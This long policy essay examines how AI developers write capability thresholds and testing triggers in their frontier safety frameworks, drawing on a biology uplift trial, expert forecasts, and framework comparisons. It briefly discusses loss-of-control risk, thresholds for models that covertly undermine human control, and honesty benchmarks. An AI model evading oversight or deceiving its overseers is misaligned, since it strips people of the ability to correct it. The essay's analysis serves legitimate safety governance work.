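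Researchers used to argue about whether abilities like these appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the method of scoring. For example, if a task takes ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task about 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 60% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump on the task. For safety commitments, the jump still matters because the harm comes from finished tasks, but a developer that measures the steps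 has a better chance of predicting it.

### Feared capabilities that did less than people expected

So far, the record supports those who worry about unexpected capabilities. But most of that record is test scores, and a high score can overstate what a model can do.

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which the player has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A leader who argued in March that models could not cope with unfamiliar problems could no longer have relied on that argument in November.

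The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that progress is fast, but it is very weak evidence about how much more damage a criminal could do with the model. A benchmark has clear rules, and the model can fail without consequences. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and weeks of delicate manual work, and the person doing it has to avoid being caught.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet, and the rest to use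 the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. This is close to the ideal experiment that Karnofsky described, with a harmless goal and the materials supplied.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It helped less with assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and named the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lowered their opinion of how much it helped, while people without it raised their estimate of how much it would have helped.

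Doubters can fairly cite this trial, but it does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. If each step is getting easier, as in the ten-step example, success at the whole task could follow quite quickly. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now old, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

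Experts were wrong about this too, but in the opposite direction, overestimating how many novices with AI would succeed. While the trial was under way, the people running it asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, expecting 40%, while the superforecasters expected 16%.

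By the time of the survey, o3 had already matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test. The experts in the earlier study had thought that this would raise the risk of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the new panel's median estimate, before it saw the trial's results, was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because these were different people and the question was slightly different. But experts, like a sceptical chief executive, may find a test result less alarming once it arrives than they had said they would. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

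Bold predictions from people who expect fast progress have also failed. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), counts that as a miss, along with Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Only one of the five forecasts it has settled came true. The site picks the loudest predictions it can find, so its score is better evidence about loud predictions than about AI.

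Biology forecasters predicted that models would pass the test years later than they did, but overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. Leaders therefore have some evidence for doubting that a model with excellent biology scores can enable an amateur to make a weapon, at least for the models of 2025. They have very little evidence for doubting that the next model will get those scores. The distinction between test scores and practical help matters much less for cyberattacks, because the work happens on a computer and requires no laboratory skill.

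### Scoring LeCun

Yann LeCun has made enough public statements about language models for outsiders to check some of them, and his record is similarly mixed.

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. LeCun mocked the decision on Twitter, writing that every new human could also spread fake news and asking whether people should stop having babies. OpenAI released the full model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. LeCun was right, and withholding that model had done little to protect the public.

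His predictions about what language models cannot learn have been less accurate. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too, but he believed that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, ordinary chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

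In March 2025, Yann LeCun said on the Big Technology Podcast that language models were systems with enormous memory that could retrieve answers but could not invent solutions to new problems. Twenty months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun could reply, perhaps rightly, that a model working with a mathematician and a proof checker is more than a language model. But developers release whole systems, which may help someone break into a hospital's network, so a doubt that applies only to the bare model doesn't help a company decide whether to release one with tools attached.

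Two of his predictions are still open. In the March 2025 interview he also said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI within two years, a period that ends in a few months. If "human-level" includes a child's manual skills, he will very probably be right. At Davos earlier that year, he predicted that something better would replace the current approach to language models in three to five years, so nobody can judge that prediction before 2028.

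Five statements are too few to give a meaningful success rate, and choosing different ones would change the score. Still, he was wrong about what a model can do with words and symbols, and most clearly right about how much harm followed. The novices' preference for YouTube over a chatbot also somewhat supports his view that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world.

### How much to allow for a wrong forecast

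A leader doesn't have to abandon a forecast because other people's have failed, but can allow for the chance of having misread the field. Take the leader who thinks that 2% of models like the next one are dangerous. Suppose that this leader admits a one-in-five chance of being badly wrong about AI, and that in that case the true figure would be 30%. Both of these numbers are invented, though 30% is also what Epoch AI's forecasters gave to OpenAI raising its rating. The overall estimate is then:

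0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

Most of the 7.6% comes from the possibility of being wrong, so the leader's confidence in the 2% estimate matters more than whether it should be 1% or 3%. That confidence also affects how far a positive test result moves the estimate. In the earlier example, one positive result raised the leader's estimate from 2% to only 16%. Starting from 7.6%, the same result raises it to about 43%. Even a leader who admits only a one-in-twenty chance of having misread the field starts at 3.4% and ends at 24%.

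The right allowance for error depends on what a leader is predicting. Past misses justify a large allowance if the prediction is that the next model will fail a test. A smaller one is probably enough if the prediction is that a model that passes will still give a novice little help in a laboratory. The evidence for that second prediction comes mainly from one trial of models from 2025, so the allowance should grow with each new generation of models that nobody has tried in a laboratory.

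## Writing the thresholds

Someone has to write a threshold before anyone can test a model against it, and a leader who expects it never to matter has little reason to write it carefully. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, only those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds. METR checked only whether thresholds existed, so the other nine include some thresholds that models would rarely reach.

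Whoever writes a threshold has to choose which capabilities to name, how severe a level to set, what to compare the model with, whether to define the level in words or test scores, and how much margin to leave. A sceptic can have a sensible reason for each choice and still write a threshold that no model will reach.

### Which capabilities to name

The capabilities listed most often, according to METR, are helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. Each capability on the list needs its own tests and safeguards, and a small company may manage only two or three well, so a short list has advantages. But a capability left off the list cannot trigger the developer's commitments.

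Reasonable criteria for choosing which outcomes get thresholds can still leave a capability out. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the company's safety framework, requires an outcome to meet four criteria. There must be a path to it that testers can simulate, and the harm must be catastrophic. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost using existing tools without general-purpose AI. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Leaders who do not expect a capability will probably see no plausible path to the harm either, so they may exclude it under the first criterion before any testing. Still, Meta has used these criteria to add loss of control, a risk that its earlier thresholds did not cover, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down.

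A leader's doubts have less influence on which risks a framework covers when the list of risks comes from outside the company. In December 2025, xAI (2025) sorted its risks into malicious use and loss of control. Its next framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, has four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation (xAI, 2026). xAI credits the European Union's Code of Practice for the analysis behind them. It still calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative", but has committed to assessing them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four domains, while the company's Preparedness Framework tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A drafter at a sceptical company could start from a list like this and ask for a written reason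 for every omission.

### How severe a level

A lower threshold gives the developer more time to prepare but causes more false alarms. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework replaced its earlier rating scale with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High for biology if it gives novices with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for High models and during development for Critical ones.

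Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its critical capability levels. For CBRN weapons, a model reaches this level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. A lower level is especially useful at a company whose leaders doubt that their models will reach the higher one, because a model will probably reach the lower level first. The company then has to declare that the level has been reached and apply some safeguards while the stakes are still moderate, and it will find out whether its procedures work.

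People who doubt that dangerous capabilities will arrive tend to picture them fully developed, which is a poor basis for a threshold. Google's highest level for AI research requires a model that can "fully automate the work of any team" improving AI at Google, at roughly the same cost. A model that could replace nine in ten of those teams would fall short, as would one that could replace them all at three times the cost. The level below it applies when a model "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, so it applies only after the speed-up has happened. Google's tracked level for stealth avoids both problems. It applies when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control, so uncertainty counts in favour of safeguards.

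Meta has made one of its cyber thresholds easier to reach. The earlier text, which appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), described an AI system that could break into a fully patched corporate network protected by the best available practices. The new text refers to the security typical for that kind of network. Most victims have typical security, so the new threshold is much closer to the point where real damage would begin.

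### What to compare the model with

A threshold based on uplift has to specify what the model is compared with. The baseline could be a world without AI, the tools of some past year, or everything available today, including rivals' models.

A developer that doubts its models will become dangerous will find the last option attractive, and there is a good argument for it. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same help, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives honest customers. But this baseline rises with every release. In a hypothetical example, 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, and a model crosses the threshold if it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points over the baseline. Two companies take turns releasing models, each 8 points better than the last. No release crosses the threshold, although the success rate reaches 21% after only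 two releases.

| Release | Novices who succeed | Gain over no AI | Gain over the best public model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A's first model | 13% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Company B's first model | 21% | 16 points | 8 points |
| Company A's second model | 29% | 24 points | 8 points |
| Company B's second model | 37% | 32 points | 8 points |

The second release crosses the threshold if the baseline is fixed, but no release crosses it if the baseline moves, even though novices have become seven times as likely to succeed. A third company that stays slightly behind the other two would always record a negative gain and could truthfully report that its models add no risk.

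The largest developers now mostly use fixed baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google measures misuse against a baseline without generative AI, according to a footnote to its CBRN level. In several of its cyber scenarios, Meta considers whether an attack has become significantly cheaper or quicker than it would be without frontier AI.

Meta's original test, in version 1.1 of its framework, was much harder to meet. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, though the lower levels used degrees of uplift. A model that made an attack ten times cheaper would not meet this test if a rich group could already have hired the experts. If two rival models had the same dangerous ability, neither would meet it, because neither would be unique. The test therefore gets harder to meet as an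 ability spreads and more people can misuse it.

In version 2, Meta mainly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. "Uniquely enable" remains in one of the two ways a model can reach the critical level, where it applies only if Meta also cannot mitigate the risk. The change is a large improvement, although a sceptic can still dispute what "substantially" means.

Fixed baselines also have problems. A control group limited to the tools of 2021 would have to avoid the AI answers that search engines now display, and each year its tools would be less like those a criminal could use. A company that trails the leaders could have to restrict a model while stronger ones are freely available, which is a serious objection if its business is releasing open weights.

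Google deals with this by considering rivals at a later stage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes thresholds for a dangerous ability from thresholds for acceptable deployment in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Google's thresholds of the first kind do not depend on rivals' models. Once a model has reached a misuse level, Google may consider that other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. The developer still has to recognise that its model is dangerous and defend any lighter safeguards as a separate decision.

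That decision can still leave people unprotected. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies that measure risk against competitors could lower their standards together, and the least careful company would then set the standard for the rest. A drafter who allows the comparison should at least count only the help a criminal could actually get from a competitor's model. A hosted model with working safeguards offers a criminal much less help than its raw ability suggests.

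### Words or scores

A threshold written in words can cover attacks that no existing test measures, and it remains usable after a benchmark goes out of date. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) presents flexibility as a virtue. But words like "meaningful" and "severe" let a sceptic decide that any particular result falls short of the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of five large developers still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

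A numerical threshold is harder to argue with, but a developer can choose the wrong number or delete it. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that was the reason for the change, but a threshold gives no protection if it is removed around the time a model passes it.

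For misalignment, the final version treated a model as acceptable to deploy if its dishonesty rate on MASK, a benchmark of honesty, was below one in two. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The limit was also very loose, since a model dishonest 49% of the time would have passed. Nor was it a capability threshold, because it measured how a model behaves rather than what it can do. In the same month, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines".

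xAI's framework of December 2025 still promised quantitative thresholds. The June 2026 version has no numerical limits. It mentions risk tiers without listing them, and leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI now names more risks than it did in 2025, but an outsider has less chance of telling whether a model has crossed a line.

A threshold that combines a test score with a written description of the capability works best if the developer must declare it reached when a model passes the score or when other evidence shows that the model fits the description. Leaders who doubt the capability could then not dismiss a high score, and a low score on an outdated test would not override other evidence.

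### How much margin

A margin allows for tests that underestimate a model, through bad luck or poor elicitation, and for models that improve between tests. Google addresses improvement between tests with "alert thresholds", which it sets slightly below its critical levels. When a model crosses one, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. But if Google judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

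Moving an alert threshold is sometimes right, because a badly placed one wastes everyone's time. But leaders who expect no dangerous capabilities will think every alert is badly placed. The size of the safety margin also depends on how fast capabilities are expected to improve. People who expect slow progress will see no need for a wide margin, and that expectation has often been wrong.

A drafter can avoid relying on the leaders' forecast by basing the margin between the alert and the threshold on recent progress. If the best models gained 12 points on a test over the last six months, and the company tests every six months, the alert should be at least 12 points below the threshold. The margin shrinks when progress slows, so sceptics who turn out to be right get a smaller margin without having to argue for it. The rule would fail if progress suddenly sped up, so a cautious company might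 double the margin.

### Cohere's framework, which has no catastrophic threshold

Cohere is the clearest example of a company that considered catastrophic thresholds and declined to write any. *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, challenged "doomsday predictions" at a conference in September 2026. Cohere called its February 2025 framework the first published version and promised to update it, but no later version appears to be public.

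Cohere's document has five parts, which cover identifying risks, reducing them, checking the results, transparency and outside research. Cohere starts with what language models are already good at and sorts the resulting risks into malicious use and accidental harm. It then rates how likely and how severe each harm is in a business setting. It rates a discriminatory CV summary high on both. It rates malware high to very high in severity but low in likelihood, because employers control how their staff use company software.

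Much of the rest is ordinary, careful security work. Cohere restricts access to unreleased weights, hires outside testers to attack its systems before major releases, and lets customers choose how strictly a model refuses. Its chief executive delegates final release decisions to its chief scientist, so the public at least knows who is responsible.

Cohere leaves out catastrophic thresholds because it considers studies of long-term risks immature and often opaque, without clear accounts of how a capability would lead to harm, though it accepts that these risks are important to consider. Its main example is biology. It argues that existing research looks at access to information but ignores the other steps that lead to an attack, and that researchers have not systematically compared language models with other sources such as the internet. It therefore concentrates on risks that are "known,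 measurable, or observable today".

Cohere's criticism of the biology research was largely fair at the time, since the usual tests measured only knowledge. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has since answered the second objection and part of the first. It compared AI with the internet as an aid to practical work, though it did not cover obtaining dangerous materials or releasing a pathogen. Its result was consistent with Cohere's view of the risk, but the trial weakened Cohere's reason for having no threshold. It showed that a randomised trial can measure this kind of help, so the risk now belongs among those that Cohere says it covers.

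The argument from business settings has also weakened. In May 2026 Cohere published the weights of Command A+, its new model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone who downloads it can use it without an employer's controls, and Cohere can't see what they do. Cohere warns in its framework that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. By that reasoning, an open download needs its own assessment.

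Gomez now describes the cyber risk as real. In Cohere's September 2026 essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he wrote that "cyber offense is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better". He denied downplaying the risks and said that AI needs guardrails, but he objected to a few large American companies writing the rules. That objection does not prevent him from writing a cyber threshold for his own models.

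Cohere may well be right that its present models would not reach such a threshold. Command A+ scored about the same as Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on the general index in Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026). A similar general score does not rule out a particular dangerous skill, but it makes it less likely that Cohere is ahead of other developers. If Cohere is right, a threshold would have required little of the company beyond testing.

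Under what Cohere calls its "bright line" for releases, a model is ready if tests show no significant regression from the models Cohere has already launched. This is a sensible way to catch a version that has become less reliable or easier to trick, but it cannot catch a dangerous capability, because a model that has become better at biology or hacking has not regressed.

Suppose two successive models both refuse 95% of requests for malware, so each answers 50 out of 1,000. If 2% of the older model's answers contain working malware, it produces one working program. If 40% of the newer model's answers do, it produces twenty. The newer model still passes because the refusal rate has not changed. The rule can also miss a gradual decline. If Cohere compared each model only with the last and treated a fall of less than two points as insignificant, ten releases could lower the refusal rate from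 95% to about 75% without any one of them failing.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Cohere also came last when Stelling and colleagues graded the same twelve frameworks that METR had counted. Most of the researchers worked at the nonprofit SaferAI. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. One researcher scored three areas and another scored the fourth, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two more researchers checked the scores for consistency.

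Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation, which had the lowest ceiling of the four areas.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
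| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median overall score was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answers to each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Almost no company had a process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list. Six companies that had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, including Mistral, had not published any and received no score.

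The grades measure drafting more than safety. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly, and a company can score well while ignoring its own promises. They checked whether each commitment was present without judging its quality. As they acknowledge, a developer could set its thresholds too high to catch anything and still score well for having them. This seriously limits the grades' usefulness for judging a developer whose leaders doubt that dangerous capabilities will appear.

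The scoring also involves judgement. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% on a broader set of evidence. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Several companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, have since replaced the versions the study graded.

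### Rewriting a vague threshold

Google's critical level for cyberattacks would benefit from a rewrite. A model reaches it if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. An outsider with the model and a month to test it would not know whose attacks to consider, how much help is sufficient or how much harm is severe. Other developers have this problem too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting cyber thresholds can be difficult.

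The version below uses illustrative numbers throughout and borrows from a Meta scenario about flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find.

> The model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Testers draw 20 programs at random from a public list of programs installed on at least ten million devices. Each program must have had a flaw that gave an attacker full control and that its makers disclosed only after the model's training data ended. At least two of three outside security professionals must judge that an expert team without generative AI would have needed at least a month to find and exploit the flaw. The model gets the unrepaired program, standard security tools and $5,000 of computing per program, with no internet access and its refusals disabled. It reaches the threshold if it exploits the flaws in at least four programs,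 but the safeguards apply once it exploits them in two. The abilities of other companies' models don't affect the result. The developer must also declare the threshold reached if other evidence shows that the model has this ability.

Setting the line at two successes instead of four leaves a margin for bad luck. Suppose a model can exploit the flaw in 20% of all such programs, so it would average four successes out of 20. If the programs are independent draws, it will score three or less about 41% of the time, and a developer with the line at four would miss it. With the line at two, the developer would miss it about 7% of the time, and a much weaker model that succeeds with only 2% of programs would set off a false alarm in about 6% of tests.

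The rewrite is narrower than Google's sentence. It does not test whether a model can trick employees or move through a company's network, and those abilities would need separate thresholds. Each new model would also need a new list of flaws. The last sentence of the rewrite covers attacks that the test does not measure, and only that sentence still depends heavily on judgement.

If a leader is sure that the company's models will fail this test but still resists the numbers, the leader probably objects to the safeguards or doubts that such attacks would do much harm. The drafter can then address that disagreement before a finished model is waiting for release.

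## Deciding when full testing must begin

A company that thinks it is a year behind the leading developers will not want to pay for full dangerous-capability evaluations of every model, which would usually find nothing. It needs a cheaper way to decide when to start them. If that decision depends on what the company's leaders expect, and they expect no dangerous capabilities, full testing may never begin, even if the thresholds are well written.

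A screening test is a cheap test of general or related ability that determines whether the company must run the full evaluations. A false alarm costs little because it leads only to more testing. The Future Society's estimates for internal and external evaluations add up to about €464,000. If a catastrophe would do €1 billion of damage, full testing is worth that price when it has more than about a 1-in-2,150 chance of preventing one. A leader who thinks 2% of such models are dangerous should pay for it even if the tests and safeguards work only a tenth of the time. A leader who thinks one in ten thousand are dangerous would not find it worth the price, so for that leader full testing has to start automatically.

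### What could start the tests

| What starts full testing | When the company knows | How a doubting developer could avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders' judgement | At any time | Expect nothing |
| The calendar | On fixed dates | Release between the dates |
| Benchmark scores | After some training | Set high limits, or count refusals as failures |
| Growth in training compute | Before training | Count raw computing power and ignore better methods |
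| A legal compute limit | Before training | Stay under the limit with efficient methods |

One advantage of relying on judgement is that senior staff know about new training data or a planned jump in model size before any benchmark could show the effect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists planned increases in model size, and whether the company can reverse a deployment, among the factors that affect when to test. A company that publishes open weights cannot reverse a release, so it should test earlier. But a developer that expects no dangerous capabilities will weigh these factors with that expectation in mind. A drafter can therefore let leaders start full testing early but not delay it.

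Benchmark scores are better evidence because they come from the model itself, but a low score does not always mean low ability. In October 2026, Mistral reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on a test that asks a model to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it. They score low because they refuse the task. A developer that relied on those scores for screening would exempt two of the strongest models in the world from full testing, so it has to run the screening test on a version of the model that does not refuse.

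### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft that a company can copy and fill in, and it combines benchmarks, compute and the calendar. The company starts under a light set of rules. These apply as long as its models score below every limit on a list of general benchmarks and every "pre-hazard" limit on benchmarks related to particular dangers, and none has had special training on chemical or biological data.

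The template then works like this:

1. A named person or team runs the benchmarks during development and before deployment, and publishes the scores with each release.
2. The team works out how the scores rise with training compute and forecasts when the models will pass the limits. The chief executive gets these forecasts periodically. An outside auditor gets the scores and forecasts every three to six months.
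3. When a model reaches any limit, the team notifies the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the company that the stricter rules apply immediately.
4. The company runs a full evaluation of that model. It runs another for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated, and at least every six months in any case.

Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a new method gets the same result with half the computing, each operation using that method counts double.

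The forecast in step 2 could be simple. Suppose a company's model scores 12% on a hacking benchmark with a limit of 20%, and the score has risen by four points with each fourfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, the score will reach the limit after two more such increases, at 16 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, the company has about a year and a half to prepare. Scores on whole tasks can jump, though, so the company might have less time.

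The template suits a skeptical developer because at step 3 nobody has to believe that the model is dangerous. The team reads a score and sends a message. But METR left the limits blank, and leaders who want no interruptions can fill in 95%. They can also change the limits later if a committee approves the change two weeks in advance.

In the template, the company promises to evaluate its models for hazardous capabilities where "there is not already strong reason to think they lack these capabilities". A developer that doubts its models could be dangerous will always think it has such a reason, so a drafter should delete this exception or let only the outside auditor rely on it.

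The suggested limits are also old. METR's example sets the general limits below the best scores of early 2024, which almost any serious new language model would now exceed. A company that adopted them today would go straight to the stricter rules, and it could fairly object that it is still far behind the frontier. The template sometimes allows a company to argue that a model lacks a capability by comparing its general ability with that of a fully evaluated model. On the same principle, a drafter could raise the limits to just below the scores of the strongest model whose full evaluation ruled the capability out. The limits would then rise only when a full evaluation showed that a stronger model also lacked the capability.

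### Magic's trigger

Magic, a small American company that builds coding models, adopted a simpler screening test in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy. If a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, Magic would add a full plan for dangerous-capability evaluations to the policy before releasing the model or developing it much further. It would halt development if the evaluations were not ready. METR's template lists a score of 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of that year, so the threshold was close to the frontier at the time. It was reasonable for automated AI research, but a programming score is weak evidence of a model's abilities in biology.

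Two years later, outsiders cannot tell whether the trigger has fired. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a new series of models and compares them with rivals on text prediction across 167 subjects, but gives no LiveCodeBench score. The largest of the new models solved 72% of a private set of competition mathematics problems after a short round of further training, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. A model that solves this many would quite likely score above 50% on LiveCodeBench too.

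Magic has not released the model, and it plans an updated policy covering deployment gates and safety requirements during training. The trigger may therefore have worked as intended, or the company may have let it lapse. It would be odd if the trigger lapsed because Magic's leaders don't expect dangerous capabilities, since the company says it wants to build aligned superintelligence.

The wording "at the end of a training run" was also ambiguous, because language models go through a long first stage of training, called pretraining, and then further stages that teach them to carry out tasks. Magic points out that tests of a model's answers are unreliable right after pretraining, because the results depend heavily on how the tester words the question. A drafter should name the stage at which the company must run the screening test, and require the company to publish the score whether or not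 it releases the model.

### Compute as a legal trigger

A company has to plan its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, before training starts. This makes compute attractive to lawmakers, who can set a threshold without waiting for agreement about what the model can do.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate the number of operations before the main training run. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold,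 or of learning that it will, which can be well before training ends.

A provider that thinks its model poses no systemic risk can argue this when it notifies the European Commission. According to the official text on the Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must reject arguments that the provider has not sufficiently substantiated. According to the guidelines, the provider has the burden of proof and should send benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is not finished. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because a model that is safe only because of them still counts as risky. The provider's duties still apply while it waits for a decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

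The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative if the provider failed to report it, or if the model is below the compute line but has equivalent capabilities or impact. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider the second kind of designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

This procedure handles leaders' disbelief better than most company frameworks do, because they have to persuade someone else before they are released from the duties. It is also fair to leaders whose doubts are sincere, because if their model really is weak, the company can show its scores. But the standard is relative. A provider succeeds by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model could be well behind the most advanced models in 2027 and still be better at hacking than any model that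 existed in 2025.

The EU's Code of Practice lets a company go without the independent outside evaluators the Code otherwise expects if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The company must know the reference model well and have reason to consider its risks acceptable. For each risk, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and know of no other difference between the models that would increase the risk.

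The benchmark condition works as a screening test, and a sceptical developer cannot easily dismiss a higher score. The other two conditions depend on what the company can foresee, so a developer that doubts the danger will find them easy to meet. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets a stricter default, in which signatories recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones. A drafter who adopts the lighter path should include that condition too.

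California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It has no rebuttal procedure like the EU's. Few companies that consider themselves far behind will use that much compute, so the threshold will rarely trigger testing at a developer whose leaders doubt that their models could be dangerous.

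### Where compute misleads

The relationship between the compute used to train a model and what the model can do keeps changing. Magic reports that one of its models predicts text about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Magic used about 1.6 × 10^23 operations and DeepSeek used 9.67 × 10^24. Both totals are below the EU's threshold, and Magic's is about a sixtieth of it. The comparison covers only pretraining, and predicting text well does not guarantee skill at a task. After a short round of further training, Magic's model solved 31% of a set of mathematics problems, while DeepSeek's solved 65%.

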